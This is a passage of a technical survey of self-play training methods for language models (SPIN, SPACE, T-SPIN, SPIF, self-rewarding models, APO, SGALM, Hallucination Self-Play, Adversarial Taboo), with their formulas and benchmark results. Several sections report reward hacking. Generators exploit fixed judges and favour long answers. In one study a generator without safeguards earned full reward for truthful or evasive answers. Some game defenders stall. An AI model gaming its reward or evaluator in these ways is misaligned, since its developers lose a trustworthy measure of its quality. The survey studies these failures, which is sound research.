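The reference answer becomes twice as likely in result A and half as likely in result B. In B, however, the generated answer's probability falls so much further that the gap is still $\log 15$, so the loss is the same. Most of the probability in B has gone to other answers. This pair contains no information about those answers, and real answers repeat too rarely for other pairs to correct the model.

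Something like result B happens in practice. *SPACE* reports that in SPIN's first round, the scores of both kinds of answer fell, and the gap widened only because the generated answers' scores fell faster. Li and colleagues also saw the reference answers become less likely in their SPIN run. They cite earlier work on DPO that links the problem to similarity between the two answers. When the answers share most of their wording, an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too.

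*Triplets* reports that in rounds 2 and 3 of SPIN, the reference answers were on average less likely than the generated ones. In round 2, the reference answer had a higher score but a lower probability than the generated one in nearly half of the examples. This is possible because the score measures the change in an answer's probability, so an answer that goes from 1% to 2% outscores one that stays at 30%. Wang and colleagues call this a mismatch between training and generation. It is less worrying than a fall in the reference answer's probability, since a model may well assign a higher probability to its own wording than to another writer's even while the difference is shrinking.

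### When the two answers become alike

Both Wang papers also blame a vanishing gap. If the generated answer is identical to the reference answer, their scores are equal whatever the weights are, and the loss stays at $\log 2$. Every setting of the weights is then optimal, which the papers say makes training unstable. (The *SPACE* paper misprints SPIN's loss as a difference between two logistic losses, but the argument also works with the correct formula.)

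This explanation is weaker than it looks. An identical pair produces no gradient, so it cannot push the model in a wrong direction. Identical pairs are also rare, because a model that matches the data distribution usually writes a different answer of the same kind as the reference. By the convexity argument behind SPIN's first theorem, changing the model's preferences between such answers raises the average loss, so the objective keeps the model where it is.

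Noise is a more likely problem. All scores return to zero at the start of a round, so every pair initially gets the same weight in the gradient, $\lambda/2$, whether the reference answer is far better or just phrased differently. Any wording the two answers share at the start cancels out, so the gradient comes from the places where they diverge. As the model improves, more of these differences are arbitrary choices of phrasing or places where the model's answer is better. Training on them can still change the weights, but there is less reason to expect the model to improve.

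### Mixing the base model into the comparison

Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, tried to stop the model from drifting by adding a second KL penalty, which holds it near the base model it had before self-play. They replaced SPIN's penalty with

$$\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\|\pi_t] + (1-\alpha)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{base}}]$$

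and showed that this is equivalent, up to a constant, to penalising distance from one blended model:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

The loss is SPIN's with $\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}$ in place of $\pi_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

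If earlier rounds have already raised the probability of the reference answer relative to the generated one, the pair starts the round with a positive gap, and the loss pushes less hard to widen it. But the loss still depends only on the gap, so results A and B have equal losses.

The blend also changes where training settles. In the earlier example with two answers, the reference data contained answer A 80% of the time and the model started at 50%. With $\alpha=0.95$ and $\lambda=1$, and rejected answers taken from the latest model, the idealised process settles at 78.9%, below the data's 80%, because the pull towards the base model never disappears.

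Alami and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for three rounds on UltraChat200k, with 50,000 pairs in the first round and 100,000 in each later one. They found that the model barely improved when $\alpha$ was below 0.8, and reported results only for $\alpha=0.95$. They compared their method with plain SPIN only in charts of MT-Bench scores, where their method looks better on humanities and science questions. They did not compare it with supervised fine-tuning. They proved that the two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty toward a blended model, but did not prove that training converges.

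Their numbers are more informative about SPIN's reuse of the previous round's answers. With the blended loss, taking rejected answers from the two most recent models raised the average on six tests from 46.65 after round 1 to 47.60 after round 3, while using only the latest model left it almost unchanged (46.63 and 46.69). Some of this difference may be noise. The two settings were identical in round 1, because only the base model existed, yet their GSM8K scores differed by 1.1 points.

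For the SPIN baselines in the opening table, the *Triplets* experiments used 50,000 generated answers in each round, all from the latest model. Leaving out answers from earlier rounds could therefore have caused part of the baselines' decline.

### SPACE: scoring each answer separately

SPACE borrows from noise contrastive estimation, a statistical technique that learns a distribution by training a classifier to separate real samples from artificial noise. The model's own answers serve as the noise. Writing $r(x,y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_t(y\mid x)\big)$ for an answer's score, the loss with equal numbers of both kinds is

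$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPACE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y)) + \log\sigma(-r(x,y'))\big]$$

One term of the loss is small when the reference answer's score is high, and the other is small when the generated answer's score is low. In the example above, the loss starts at 1.39 and falls to 0.53 in result A but only to 1.13 in result B. SPACE thus favours raising the reference answer's probability, but it doesn't rule out a fall in that probability, since result B still has a lower loss than the starting point.

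Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model matches the data distribution, and that a model which has reached this distribution stays there. The proof makes the same idealised assumptions as the SPIN theorems, under which SPIN with $\lambda=1$ does equally well, so it does not establish that SPACE is more stable. That claim rests on the experiments, which gave these averages over ten tests:

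| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.83 | 52.43 |
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 49.33 | 48.57 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.46 | 49.00 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 48.25 | 47.26 |

SPACE improved in every round on both models, although on Zephyr it was only 0.2 points ahead of SPIN after round 3. About three-quarters of its gain on Mistral came from IFEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. The reference answers' scores rose in the first round. In the next two rounds they stayed near zero while the generated answers' scores kept falling, so by then SPACE was mostly making the model's old answers less likely.

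The experiments are also a cleaner test than the original of whether new opponents help. With extra passes over the first round's answers, Mistral's score levelled off below the score it reached in round 2 after two passes over newly generated answers. Both rounds had 50,000 generated answers, so the number of pairs cannot explain the difference. Generating three answers per prompt instead of one raised the average score in round 1 (51.25 against 50.18), but by round 3 the averages were equal. A round took about four hours on eight H100 GPUs with one answer per prompt, and more than eleven with three.

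Li and colleagues, who analysed SPIN as adversarial imitation learning, tested SPACE independently. After three rounds, SPACE beat SPIN by 0.9 points on Qwen3-4B and by about 0.3 on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B. It beat supervised fine-tuning by 0.8 points on Qwen3-4B, 0.5 on Mistral-7B and 0.3 on Qwen3-14B. Their four tests leave out the three on which SPACE had previously gained most, which may explain why its lead was smaller here.

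The team-based method that Li and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5-1.5B keeps SPIN's gap but multiplies the reference answer's score by a factor greater than one whenever that score is zero or negative. This penalizes a fall in the reference answer's probability more heavily. The method also trains against the three most recent models, much as SPIN reuses older answers.

### The triplet method

The triplet method, called T-SPIN, adds a third answer $y_0$, which the starting model writes once before the first round. The model learns to rank the reference answer above its latest answer, and its latest answer above $y_0$:

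$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{T}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(a\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - a\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big) + b\,\ell\big(a\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x) - a\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The experiments used $a=1$ throughout. They set $b=0$ in the first round, when $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model, and $b=0.1$ afterwards. The comparison with $y_0$ is meant to give the model something to learn even when its latest answers resemble the reference answers.

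T-SPIN also drops the previous round's model from the loss. Wang and colleagues replaced SPIN's KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many answers. The score that fits this objective is the answer's log-probability, so a higher score always means a more likely answer. In the rounds they plotted, the reference answers remained more likely than the generated ones. But the loss still depends only on differences between scores, so T-SPIN does not distinguish results A and B on that pair, because both make the reference answer exactly five times as likely as the generated one.

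The paper proves formulas for the ideal generator and the gradient but does not prove convergence, and the two-answer example suggests why that would be hard. Suppose the model already matches the data, with A at 80%. Pairs with A as the reference and B as the generated answer are as common as the reverse, so the first term is lowest when A and B have equal scores. Equal scores mean that nothing has changed since the last round in SPIN, but in T-SPIN they mean that A and B have equal probabilities. With the experimental values of $a$ and $b$, and a starting model that gives A 50%, the best next model would give A only 54%. Real training is far from this ideal, but the theory does not guarantee that T-SPIN stays at the data distribution.

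The measured results are better. Both self-play methods had 50,000 reference answers and five rounds, while supervised fine-tuning used all 200,000 answers in the dataset. The scores are averages over ten tests:

| | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN, round 5 | T-SPIN, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 42.01 | 40.62 | 43.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.51 | 44.17 | 42.32 | 45.02 |

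T-SPIN improved in every round on both models. On Zephyr, it reached 42.56 after two rounds, while two passes of supervised fine-tuning on the same 50,000 examples reached 40.65.

Some of the gains on Zephyr, however, may be recovery from a mismatch in prompt format. Zephyr had already been fine-tuned on this dataset, and Chen and colleagues had found that another pass lowered its average score, but here more fine-tuning raised it by 3.45 points. The starting model also scored 2.76 on IFEval, compared with 23.63 for the Mistral model it was built from. Such a mismatch could explain both results. IFEval accounts for about four-fifths of T-SPIN's lead over supervised fine-tuning on Zephyr.

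In an ablation that removed the previous model from the loss but did not add $y_0$, the Zephyr average after round 5 was 41.79. Removing the previous model therefore accounts for about 1.2 points of the lead over SPIN, and adding $y_0$ accounts for the other 1.7.

The *SPACE* paper compares its method with supervised fine-tuning only in a graph for Mistral, where two rounds on 50,000 examples beat fine-tuning on 200,000. On the eight tests it shares with the *Triplets* paper, SPACE and T-SPIN average 50.8 and 51.0 on Mistral after five rounds, against 49.6 for supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset. On Zephyr, T-SPIN averages 48.9, while SPACE averages 47.1, about the same as supervised fine-tuning at 47.2.

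### Limiting the size of the scores

The imitation-learning analysis by Li and colleagues traces the instability to SPIN's unbounded scores. Their repair, SPIF, gives each kind of answer a target score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda r(x,y) - \tfrac1c)^2\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda r(x,y') + \tfrac1c)^2\big]$$

Here $r$ is the log-ratio from SPACE and $c$ sets the targets. Another term discourages large changes within a round. Once an answer's score reaches its target, pushing it further raises the loss, and so does letting the reference answer's score fall. During training, the gradient stayed between about 10 and 100, far steadier than SPIN's.

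After three rounds, SPIF led SPIN by 1.9 points on Qwen3-4B, 1.1 on Mistral-7B and 0.7 on Qwen3-14B. Its leads over supervised fine-tuning were similar. These results are averages over five random seeds, so they are more reliable than a single run, but SPIF's developers ran the comparison.

### The same ceiling

Even with these repairs, the reference answers still limit how good the model can become. SPACE reaches its optimum when the model matches the distribution of those answers, and SPIF minimises a statistical distance to that distribution. The blended model of Alami and colleagues stops slightly short of it. T-SPIN always ranks the reference answer above the model's own, even on prompts where the model's answer is better.

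T-SPIN's lead over supervised fine-tuning on four times as much data is consistent with this, because fine-tuning on a finite dataset may not reach the ceiling either, and benchmark scores do not measure how closely a model's answers match the reference distribution. The experiments support the narrower claim that a better loss can improve a model more using the same answers, with fewer setbacks between rounds. Both Wang papers leave self-play with a changing target to future work.

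## Discriminators and reward models trained alongside the generator

A generator can surpass the reference answers only if its judge can prefer the generator's answers to them. A reward model or a language model with a grading prompt can serve as this judge, but reward hacking returns if the judge stays fixed while the generator trains.

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective shows why. Suppose the judge's score is an answer's true quality $q$ plus an error $\varepsilon$. The ideal generator is then

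$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In the ideal case, an error in the judge's score affects an answer's probability exactly as much as an equal difference in quality. With $\beta=0.1$, overrating an answer by one point makes it about 22,000 times more likely relative to an equally good answer with a correct score. Real training moves in the same direction but stops far short of this ideal.

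The errors also tend to grow. A reward model learns from answers that people compared before the generator's training began. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) describes how, after a few updates, the generator writes answers unlike those in the comparisons, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Developers can repeatedly pay people to compare the new answers, or they can update the reward model automatically, though an automatic update still needs a source of information about which answers are good.

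### A model that grades its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both generator and judge, hoping that each role would improve the other. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from the Open Assistant dataset and 1,630 grading examples, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. A model wrote the grading examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as human annotators had.

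In each round of self-training, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each one three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a preference pair, and DPO trained the next model on these pairs, using about 4,000 in the first round and 7,000 in the second. A separate, fixed model wrote the prompts.

| | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
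| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

Grading examples raised the judge's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7% before self-training began. During self-training, which added no further grading examples, the generator's win rate doubled but the judge's agreement rose by only three points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the judge improved only because the model became better at following instructions in general.

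The three-point gain does not settle the main worry, reward hacking, because the researchers measured the judge on answers written by people. Reward hacking would show up in the judge's grades for the model's own, increasingly long answers. The researchers acknowledged that length may explain part of the higher win rate and left open whether reward hacking occurs in their setup. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, later models did better against the fine-tuned baseline, as they did in GPT-4's evaluation, but the researchers did the annotation themselves.

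*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes both saturated feedback and reward hacking in self-rewarding to a judge that doesn't improve. It describes a successor, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own judgements, so that DPO can train the judge as well as the generator. The method includes a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. However, the same model generates the answers, judges them and grades the judgements, so a mistake common to all three roles can survive every round. Self-rewarding was also weak at mathematics, which *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses by having the model judge individual reasoning steps.

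A simplified version of self-rewarding makes this danger easy to calculate. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model whose reward for an answer is its own log-probability, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. With the current model as the reference, the KL-penalised solution becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares the odds between any two answers. If a model starts by giving one of two answers a probability of 60%, that probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether the answer is right or wrong.

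Such training can still help when the more probable answers are usually correct. Cao and colleagues cite evidence that this holds fairly well for pretrained models. They also warn that training for helpfulness makes a model's probabilities less reliable, which harms repeated self-improvement.

### The Consensus Game: agreement without training

A model may answer a question and then, when given a second prompt, reject that answer as incorrect. In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) reconcile the two responses through a game played while the model is answering, without changing its weights.

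A coin flip selects the word "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator sees the result. The generator picks an answer $y$ from a list of candidates, and the discriminator guesses which word the coin selected. The game is cooperative, and both players score a point if the guess is right.

The payoff alone does not favour the truth. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the generator could pick Nairobi for "correct" and Honolulu for "incorrect", and the discriminator could interpret the answers accordingly. The players would then win every time, so this too is a Nash equilibrium. Jacob and colleagues exclude it by adding a KL penalty to each player's payoff. For the generator, with $v$ standing for the coin's word, the payoff is

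$$u_G = \frac12\sum_{v}\sum_{y}\pi_G(y\mid v)\,\pi_D(v\mid y) - \lambda_G\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_G\,\|\,\pi_G^{(1)}\big]$$

The generator's initial strategy $\pi_G^{(1)}$ comes from the language model's probabilities, and the discriminator has a matching penalty. The players adjust their strategies over 5,000 steps, which takes about 0.2 seconds per question.

The game raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 47.3% to 58.3%. A simpler re-ranking, which compares an answer's probability under the prompts "Answer" and "Incorrect Answer", reached 56.5%. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the game scored 23.0% on GSM8K, against 22.5% for a majority vote. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it scored 61.1% with the default settings, below the 69.2% from the discriminator's initial judgements alone. The penalties keep both players near the model's initial probabilities,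 so if those probabilities favour Nairobi in both roles, the equilibrium will too.

### Adversarial Preference Optimization: a GAN with human preferences

Adversarial Preference Optimization (APO) is an early attempt, from 2023, to update the judge with outside information. A language model plays the generator and a separate reward model plays the discriminator. For each prompt in one part of the data, the researchers obtained a "golden" answer, and the two players compete over the difference between golden and generated answers:

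$$\min_{r}\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathrm{gold}}[r(x,y)]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]<\eta_1,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q_r]<\eta_2$$

The generator is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while the reward model is trained to score golden answers above generated ones. The limit $\eta_1$ keeps the generator near its starting point. In the other constraint, $P$ is the probability that people prefer one answer to another, and $Q_r$ is the Bradley-Terry prediction of that probability from the reward model's scores. The limit $\eta_2$ keeps the reward model predicting human choices while it learns to recognise the generator's answers.

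In practice, the reward model trains on two kinds of preference pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_{\mathrm{gold}})-r(x,y'))\big] - \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big]$$

The first term pairs a golden answer with an answer $y'$ from the current generator and always labels the golden answer as better, much as SPIN does with its reference answers. The second term uses pairs in which people chose the better answer.

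The players take turns training, each for one pass through its data while the other stays frozen. During its turn, the generator writes four answers to each of 66,000 prompts, and the reward model scores them. The researchers then trained the generator on these scores with a standard method, either DPO, RRHF (a ranking loss), or rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the generator on its highest-scoring answers.

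The human choices came from 20,000 prompts in the Helpful and Harmless dataset. The golden answers to those prompts came from GPT-4, because the researchers lacked the resources to collect them from people. The table shows how often each reward model predicted human choices on unseen pairs. Calibration error measures how far a model's predicted probabilities were from the observed frequencies.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
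|---|---|---|
| Trained on human pairs only | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| The same, with further training on human pairs | 63.5% | 0.041 |
| APO, round 1 | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| APO, round 2 | 67.1% | 0.025 |
| APO, round 3 | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| APO without human pairs | 56.6% | 0.167 |

Without the human pairs, the reward model's accuracy fell close to chance (50%). It only had to distinguish GPT-4's answers from a 7-billion-parameter model's, and style or length may be enough to do that. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a discriminator can do well at its training task while failing to predict what people prefer.

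Most of the accuracy gain came in round 1, before the reward model had seen any answers from a generator trained in the game. The later rounds, which test whether the two players improve together, added 0.9 points. The researchers ran these rounds only with rejection sampling, and the generator's lead over ordinary rejection sampling grew with each round.

The benefit to the generator after one round depended on the training method. A Llama 2 generator trained with DPO won 74.2% of comparisons with its starting point when it used APO's reward model, and 68.9% when it used the ordinary one. With rejection sampling, the figures were 36.4% and 35.8%. These comparisons favour APO because its reward model learned from GPT-4's golden answers and the ordinary one did not. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* includes a model fine-tuned directly on the golden answers. The models trained with DPO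 outscored it with either reward model, but APO with rejection sampling did not. A fairer test would fine-tune the generator on GPT-4's answers first and then apply ordinary DPO.

The researchers normally retrained the reward model from its original weights in each round. When they continued from the previous round's weights instead, the generator had the highest score in round 2, but training failed in round 3. By then the reward model's calibration error had reached 0.093. All these results come from 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old.

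### SGALM: generator and discriminator in one model

Self-Generative Adversarial LLM (SGALM) does without human preference pairs and, in its main version, without a second network. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, start with a set of real examples, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. As generator, the model reads four of them at random and writes a new problem and solution. As discriminator, it reads a single example $z$ and answers "Real" if a person wrote it or "Fake" if a language model did. The score comes from the probabilities of these two words:

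$$D_\theta(z) = \frac{p_\theta(\text{Real}\mid z)}{p_\theta(\text{Real}\mid z)+p_\theta(\text{Fake}\mid z)}$$

The discriminator's update uses the GAN objective to raise $D_\theta$ on real examples and lower it on generated ones. The generator's update then makes high-scoring samples more likely. Both updates change the same weights, so the discriminator's loss could in principle fall because the generator got worse. To prevent this, each update uses a frozen copy of the model for the other role.

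SGALM treats every generated example as fake, much as SPIN treats every generated answer as the worse one, a practice Wu and colleagues criticise. But SGALM's score varies between examples, so the generator can still receive a high reward for a convincing one.

#### The equilibrium claim

The original GAN proof carries over, so at equilibrium the generator again matches the real data. Another theorem extends this result from generation with four examples to the model's behaviour without any examples.

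Like the original proof, this one identifies the equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches it. It adds the assumption that the model infers the most likely domain from its examples and generates from that domain's distribution. At the equilibrium, the model assigns zero prior probability to every domain except the training one, which, taken literally, means it has forgotten all the others. Wu and colleagues tested each model only on its training domain.

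Training stayed far from equilibrium, where the discriminator would give both real and generated problems an average score of 0.5. It began by rating almost everything as real. After four rounds on GSM8K, its average score was 0.94 for real problems and 0.07 for generated ones. Unseen real problems had scores similar to those from the training set, so the discriminator had not simply memorised its examples.

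Wu and colleagues could not identify what distinguished the generated problems from real ones, but the paper's samples suggest one possibility. In the highest- and lowest-scoring generated problems from round 4, a blank line separates question and solution, while the real problems have a single line break and the label "A:". If a discriminator relied on such a cue, its scores would not measure whether the arithmetic was right.

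When almost all generated samples score near zero, the generator learns little from the GAN objective, as Goodfellow and colleagues had warned. Wu and colleagues therefore rescale the rewards within each batch, so the generator learns from the differences between its samples.

#### Accuracy and synthetic data

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and three separate training sets: 7,470 problems from GSM8K, 1,120 from ARC-Challenge and 120 from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

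| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.95 | 48.04 | 72.37 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.61 | 51.39 | 71.60 |
| SPIN | 69.29 | 48.85 | 71.21 |
| Self-rewarding | 68.83 | 48.01 | 73.15 |
| Best of the other methods tested | 69.77 | 51.65 | 71.98 |
| SGALM, separate models | 72.65 | 51.65 | 76.26 |
| SGALM, one model | 72.71 | 53.02 | 75.10 |

The error margins are between 1 and 2 points. SGALM's lead over the best competing method exceeds their combined margins only on GSM8K. Sharing one set of weights makes no consistent difference to accuracy, but it roughly halves the resources needed for training. SPIN and two other methods that reuse the original questions fell below the untrained model over successive rounds. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on small datasets, which generating new questions can reduce.

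They also used SGALM to produce training data for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They generated eight times as many problems as they needed and kept those the discriminator rated most real. They ran this experiment only on GSM8K, adding one, two or four times as many synthetic problems as real ones. Fine-tuning on the real problems alone gave 57.16%.

| Source of synthetic problems | 1× | 2× | 4× |
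|---|---|---|---|
| The untrained 3B model, no filter | 57.83 | 57.04 | 54.25 |
| The untrained 3B model, solutions chosen by majority vote | 57.95 | 58.82 | 57.80 |
| SGALM, filtered by its discriminator | 58.25 | 59.56 | 59.73 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the rise from 58.25 to 59.73 is weak evidence of the reported "positive scaling". The 5.5-point lead over unfiltered data at 4× is more convincing. That comparison does not separate the effect of the trained generator from that of the filter, because SGALM's data benefited from both.

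Wu and colleagues report no mode collapse, but 28% of the GSM8K problems generated after round 4 began with the words "A bakery". They point out that the texts soon diverge, with only 1.25% continuing "makes cupcakes", and that the untrained model showed a similar tendency. The divergence rules out the extreme case of collapse, in which a generator repeats one output. But the openings in GSM8K itself are much more varied, so the generator does not match the data.

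### Hallucination Self-Play: training the detector

In most generator-discriminator schemes, the developer wants to keep the generator. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is instead designed to produce a discriminator, a small model that detects unsupported statements in answers based on retrieved documents. The generator deliberately writes answers containing unsupported statements and earns a reward when the discriminator misses them. It has the incentives of an attacker, but its output is used only to train the discriminator.

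The generator and detector start from the same base model and then have separate weights. The detector first trains on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. The generator begins with only a prompt asking for a plausible but incorrect answer. Its questions and documents come from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset that also supplies the correct answers.

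#### Two rewards and two turns

While the generator trains, the detector is frozen and judges each generated answer ten times. If $a$ is the share of judgements that correctly flag the answer, the generator's basic reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{basic}} = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a=0\\ 1-a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An answer that the detector catches once in ten tries gets a reward of 0.9, and one that it always catches gets 0. An answer that it never catches also gets 0, because the aim is to find examples that are hard but learnable.

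A generator can earn this reward by writing a truthful response, which the detector will seldom flag. The program would still label the response as a hallucination and train the detector on that false label. Yang and colleagues therefore let a response earn the reward only if it omits the correct answer from HotpotQA or names a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the documents. The generator then began producing refusals and evasive replies, which also omit the correct answer, so the team added a penalty of −1 for these.

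Next, the frozen generator writes new examples, and the previous detector selects those that are difficult but learnable. The base model supplies truthful answers for balance, which a filter first checks against the correct answers. The detector trains on this mixture, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The improved detector then becomes the frozen judge for the generator's next turn.

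#### Measured reward hacking

To test the safeguards, Yang and colleagues removed them and examined 500 generated answers for each version. They checked ten of these by hand to see whether each really contained a hallucination.

| | Real hallucinations, of 10 checked | Average reward | Answers usable for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards | 9 | 0.288 | 91 of 500 |
| No penalty for evasion | 7 | 0.333 | 277 of 500 |
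| No checks | 0 | 1.000 | 500 of 500 |
| Neither safeguard | 0 | 1.000 | 500 of 500 |

Without the checks, the generator earned the highest reward for answers with nothing wrong with them. Ten answers are enough to show a failure this complete, but too few to establish that the evasion penalty improved the rate from seven to nine out of ten. The published formula cannot give more than 0.9 with ten judgements, so the versions without checks, which averaged 1.000, presumably used a different reward.

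The checks tie the labels only loosely to facts outside the game. For example, an answer can omit the expected name without contradicting the documents. One of the ten answers checked by hand was harmless, which suggests that some false labels still reach the detector.

#### Detection scores

The main score is F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are unsupported (precision) with the share of unsupported answers that the detector flags (recall). On RAGTruth, a Qwen2.5-7B detector that reasons before giving its verdict improved over three rounds from 72.9 to 73.8 and then 74.3. The same kind of detector scored 70.1 when trained by reinforcement learning on the human labels alone. Over the whole process, recall rose from 63.1% to 72.4%, while precision fell from 79.6% to 77.2%.

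Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to compare a detector trained with the evolving generator to one trained with a fixed generator. They gave both detectors the same amount of reinforcement learning and evaluated them on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 detection tests.

| | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving generator | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Fixed generator | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

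Training against a fixed generator helped the detector almost as much in round 1, but a second round against it lowered the detector's average score by nearly ten points. This is the most direct evidence from these schemes that updating the opponent matters, although it comes from one model and two rounds. The average also hides some losses with the evolving generator, including a drop from 93.5 to 88.1 on the collection's relabelled portion of RAGTruth.

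People marked the passages in RAGTruth and supplied the answers in HotpotQA, although Yang and colleagues describe the process as free of external supervision. They report that their 7-billion-parameter detector nearly matched GPT-4o, which scored 74.5 on the main RAGTruth test. Much of the performance came from the human labels. A version of the same 7B model that gives its verdict without first reasoning scored 78.9 after ordinary fine-tuning on RAGTruth, and one round of self-play raised this to 80.5.

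## Adversarial Taboo: a word game as a source of training data

In Adversarial Taboo, the outcome depends on whether a player says a particular word, which a short program can check. In the schemes described so far, the winner is decided by comparing answers with reference answers, human labels or a model's opinion. *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (Yao, Zhong et al., 2019) proposed the game as a test of conversational skill. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu et al., 2024) used it to generate training data, with a method called SPAG (self-play of adversarial language games).

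### The rules

The attacker receives a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it in conversation, without saying it first. The defender knows a secret word exists but not what it is. It has one chance to name the word, using a fixed sentence that begins "I know the word!" The defender wins if it guesses correctly and loses if it says the word in an ordinary sentence.

Suppose the word is "bridge". The attacker mentions that a wide river divides its home town and asks how to get a piano to the other side. If the defender suggests hiring a van and driving over the bridge, the attacker wins.

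Suppose the defender suggests a ferry instead. The attacker replies that the ferry stopped running in 1932, when engineers finished a steel arch across the water, and asks what people have used since. The defender infers that the target word is "bridge", declares it, and wins. The defender came up with the same word in both games, but identified it as the target only in this one.

The two papers use slightly different rules. In the version by Yao and colleagues, the game continues after a wrong guess, and two language models check that every sentence is fluent and relevant to the conversation. In SPAG, a wrong guess loses the game, and nothing checks fluency or relevance. In both versions, the game is a tie if neither player has won when the turns run out.

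Yao and colleagues did not train models through self-play. They wrote strategies by hand and ran them against each other, with a question generator as the attacker and a question-answering system as the defender. Each new strategy was designed to beat the one before it:

| Attacker's strategy | Defender's strategy | Attacker wins | Defender wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the target word directly | Answer every question | 99.5% | none |
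| Ask about the target word directly | Guess when confident | 39.7% | 59.9% |
| Ask about related topics | Guess when confident | 70.8% | 26.1% |
| Ask about related topics | Also avoid the likeliest answer | 55.7% | 28.5% |

This is the kind of escalation that self-play is supposed to produce without anyone writing the strategies.

### What a program can and cannot judge

The rules of Adversarial Taboo determine the winner, as they do in Go, so there is no reward model to exploit. The game covers far more subject matter than Go because each target word starts a conversation on a different topic. Cheng and colleagues chose Adversarial Taboo over negotiation and red-teaming games because those needed human judgement or a reward model to decide the outcome.

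Their program lists the forms of each target word, such as plurals and conjugated verbs, and searches the players' messages for them. The matching is imprecise. In one sample game with the target word "vaccine", the defender said "vaccination" in its first reply, and the program let the game continue. In another, the program accepted "rays" as a correct guess for "ray".

Without a relevance check, the program also cannot distinguish good conversation from stalling. A defender could avoid the word forever by answering every question with a request for another clue. In a sample game about pandas, the defender asked for more clues twice, although the attacker had opened by describing a black-and-white animal native to China. Stalling helps the defender avoid losing, but a tie earns no reward, so the training reinforces stalling only if the defender goes on to win.

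### How SPAG trains a model

#### Learning the game from GPT-4

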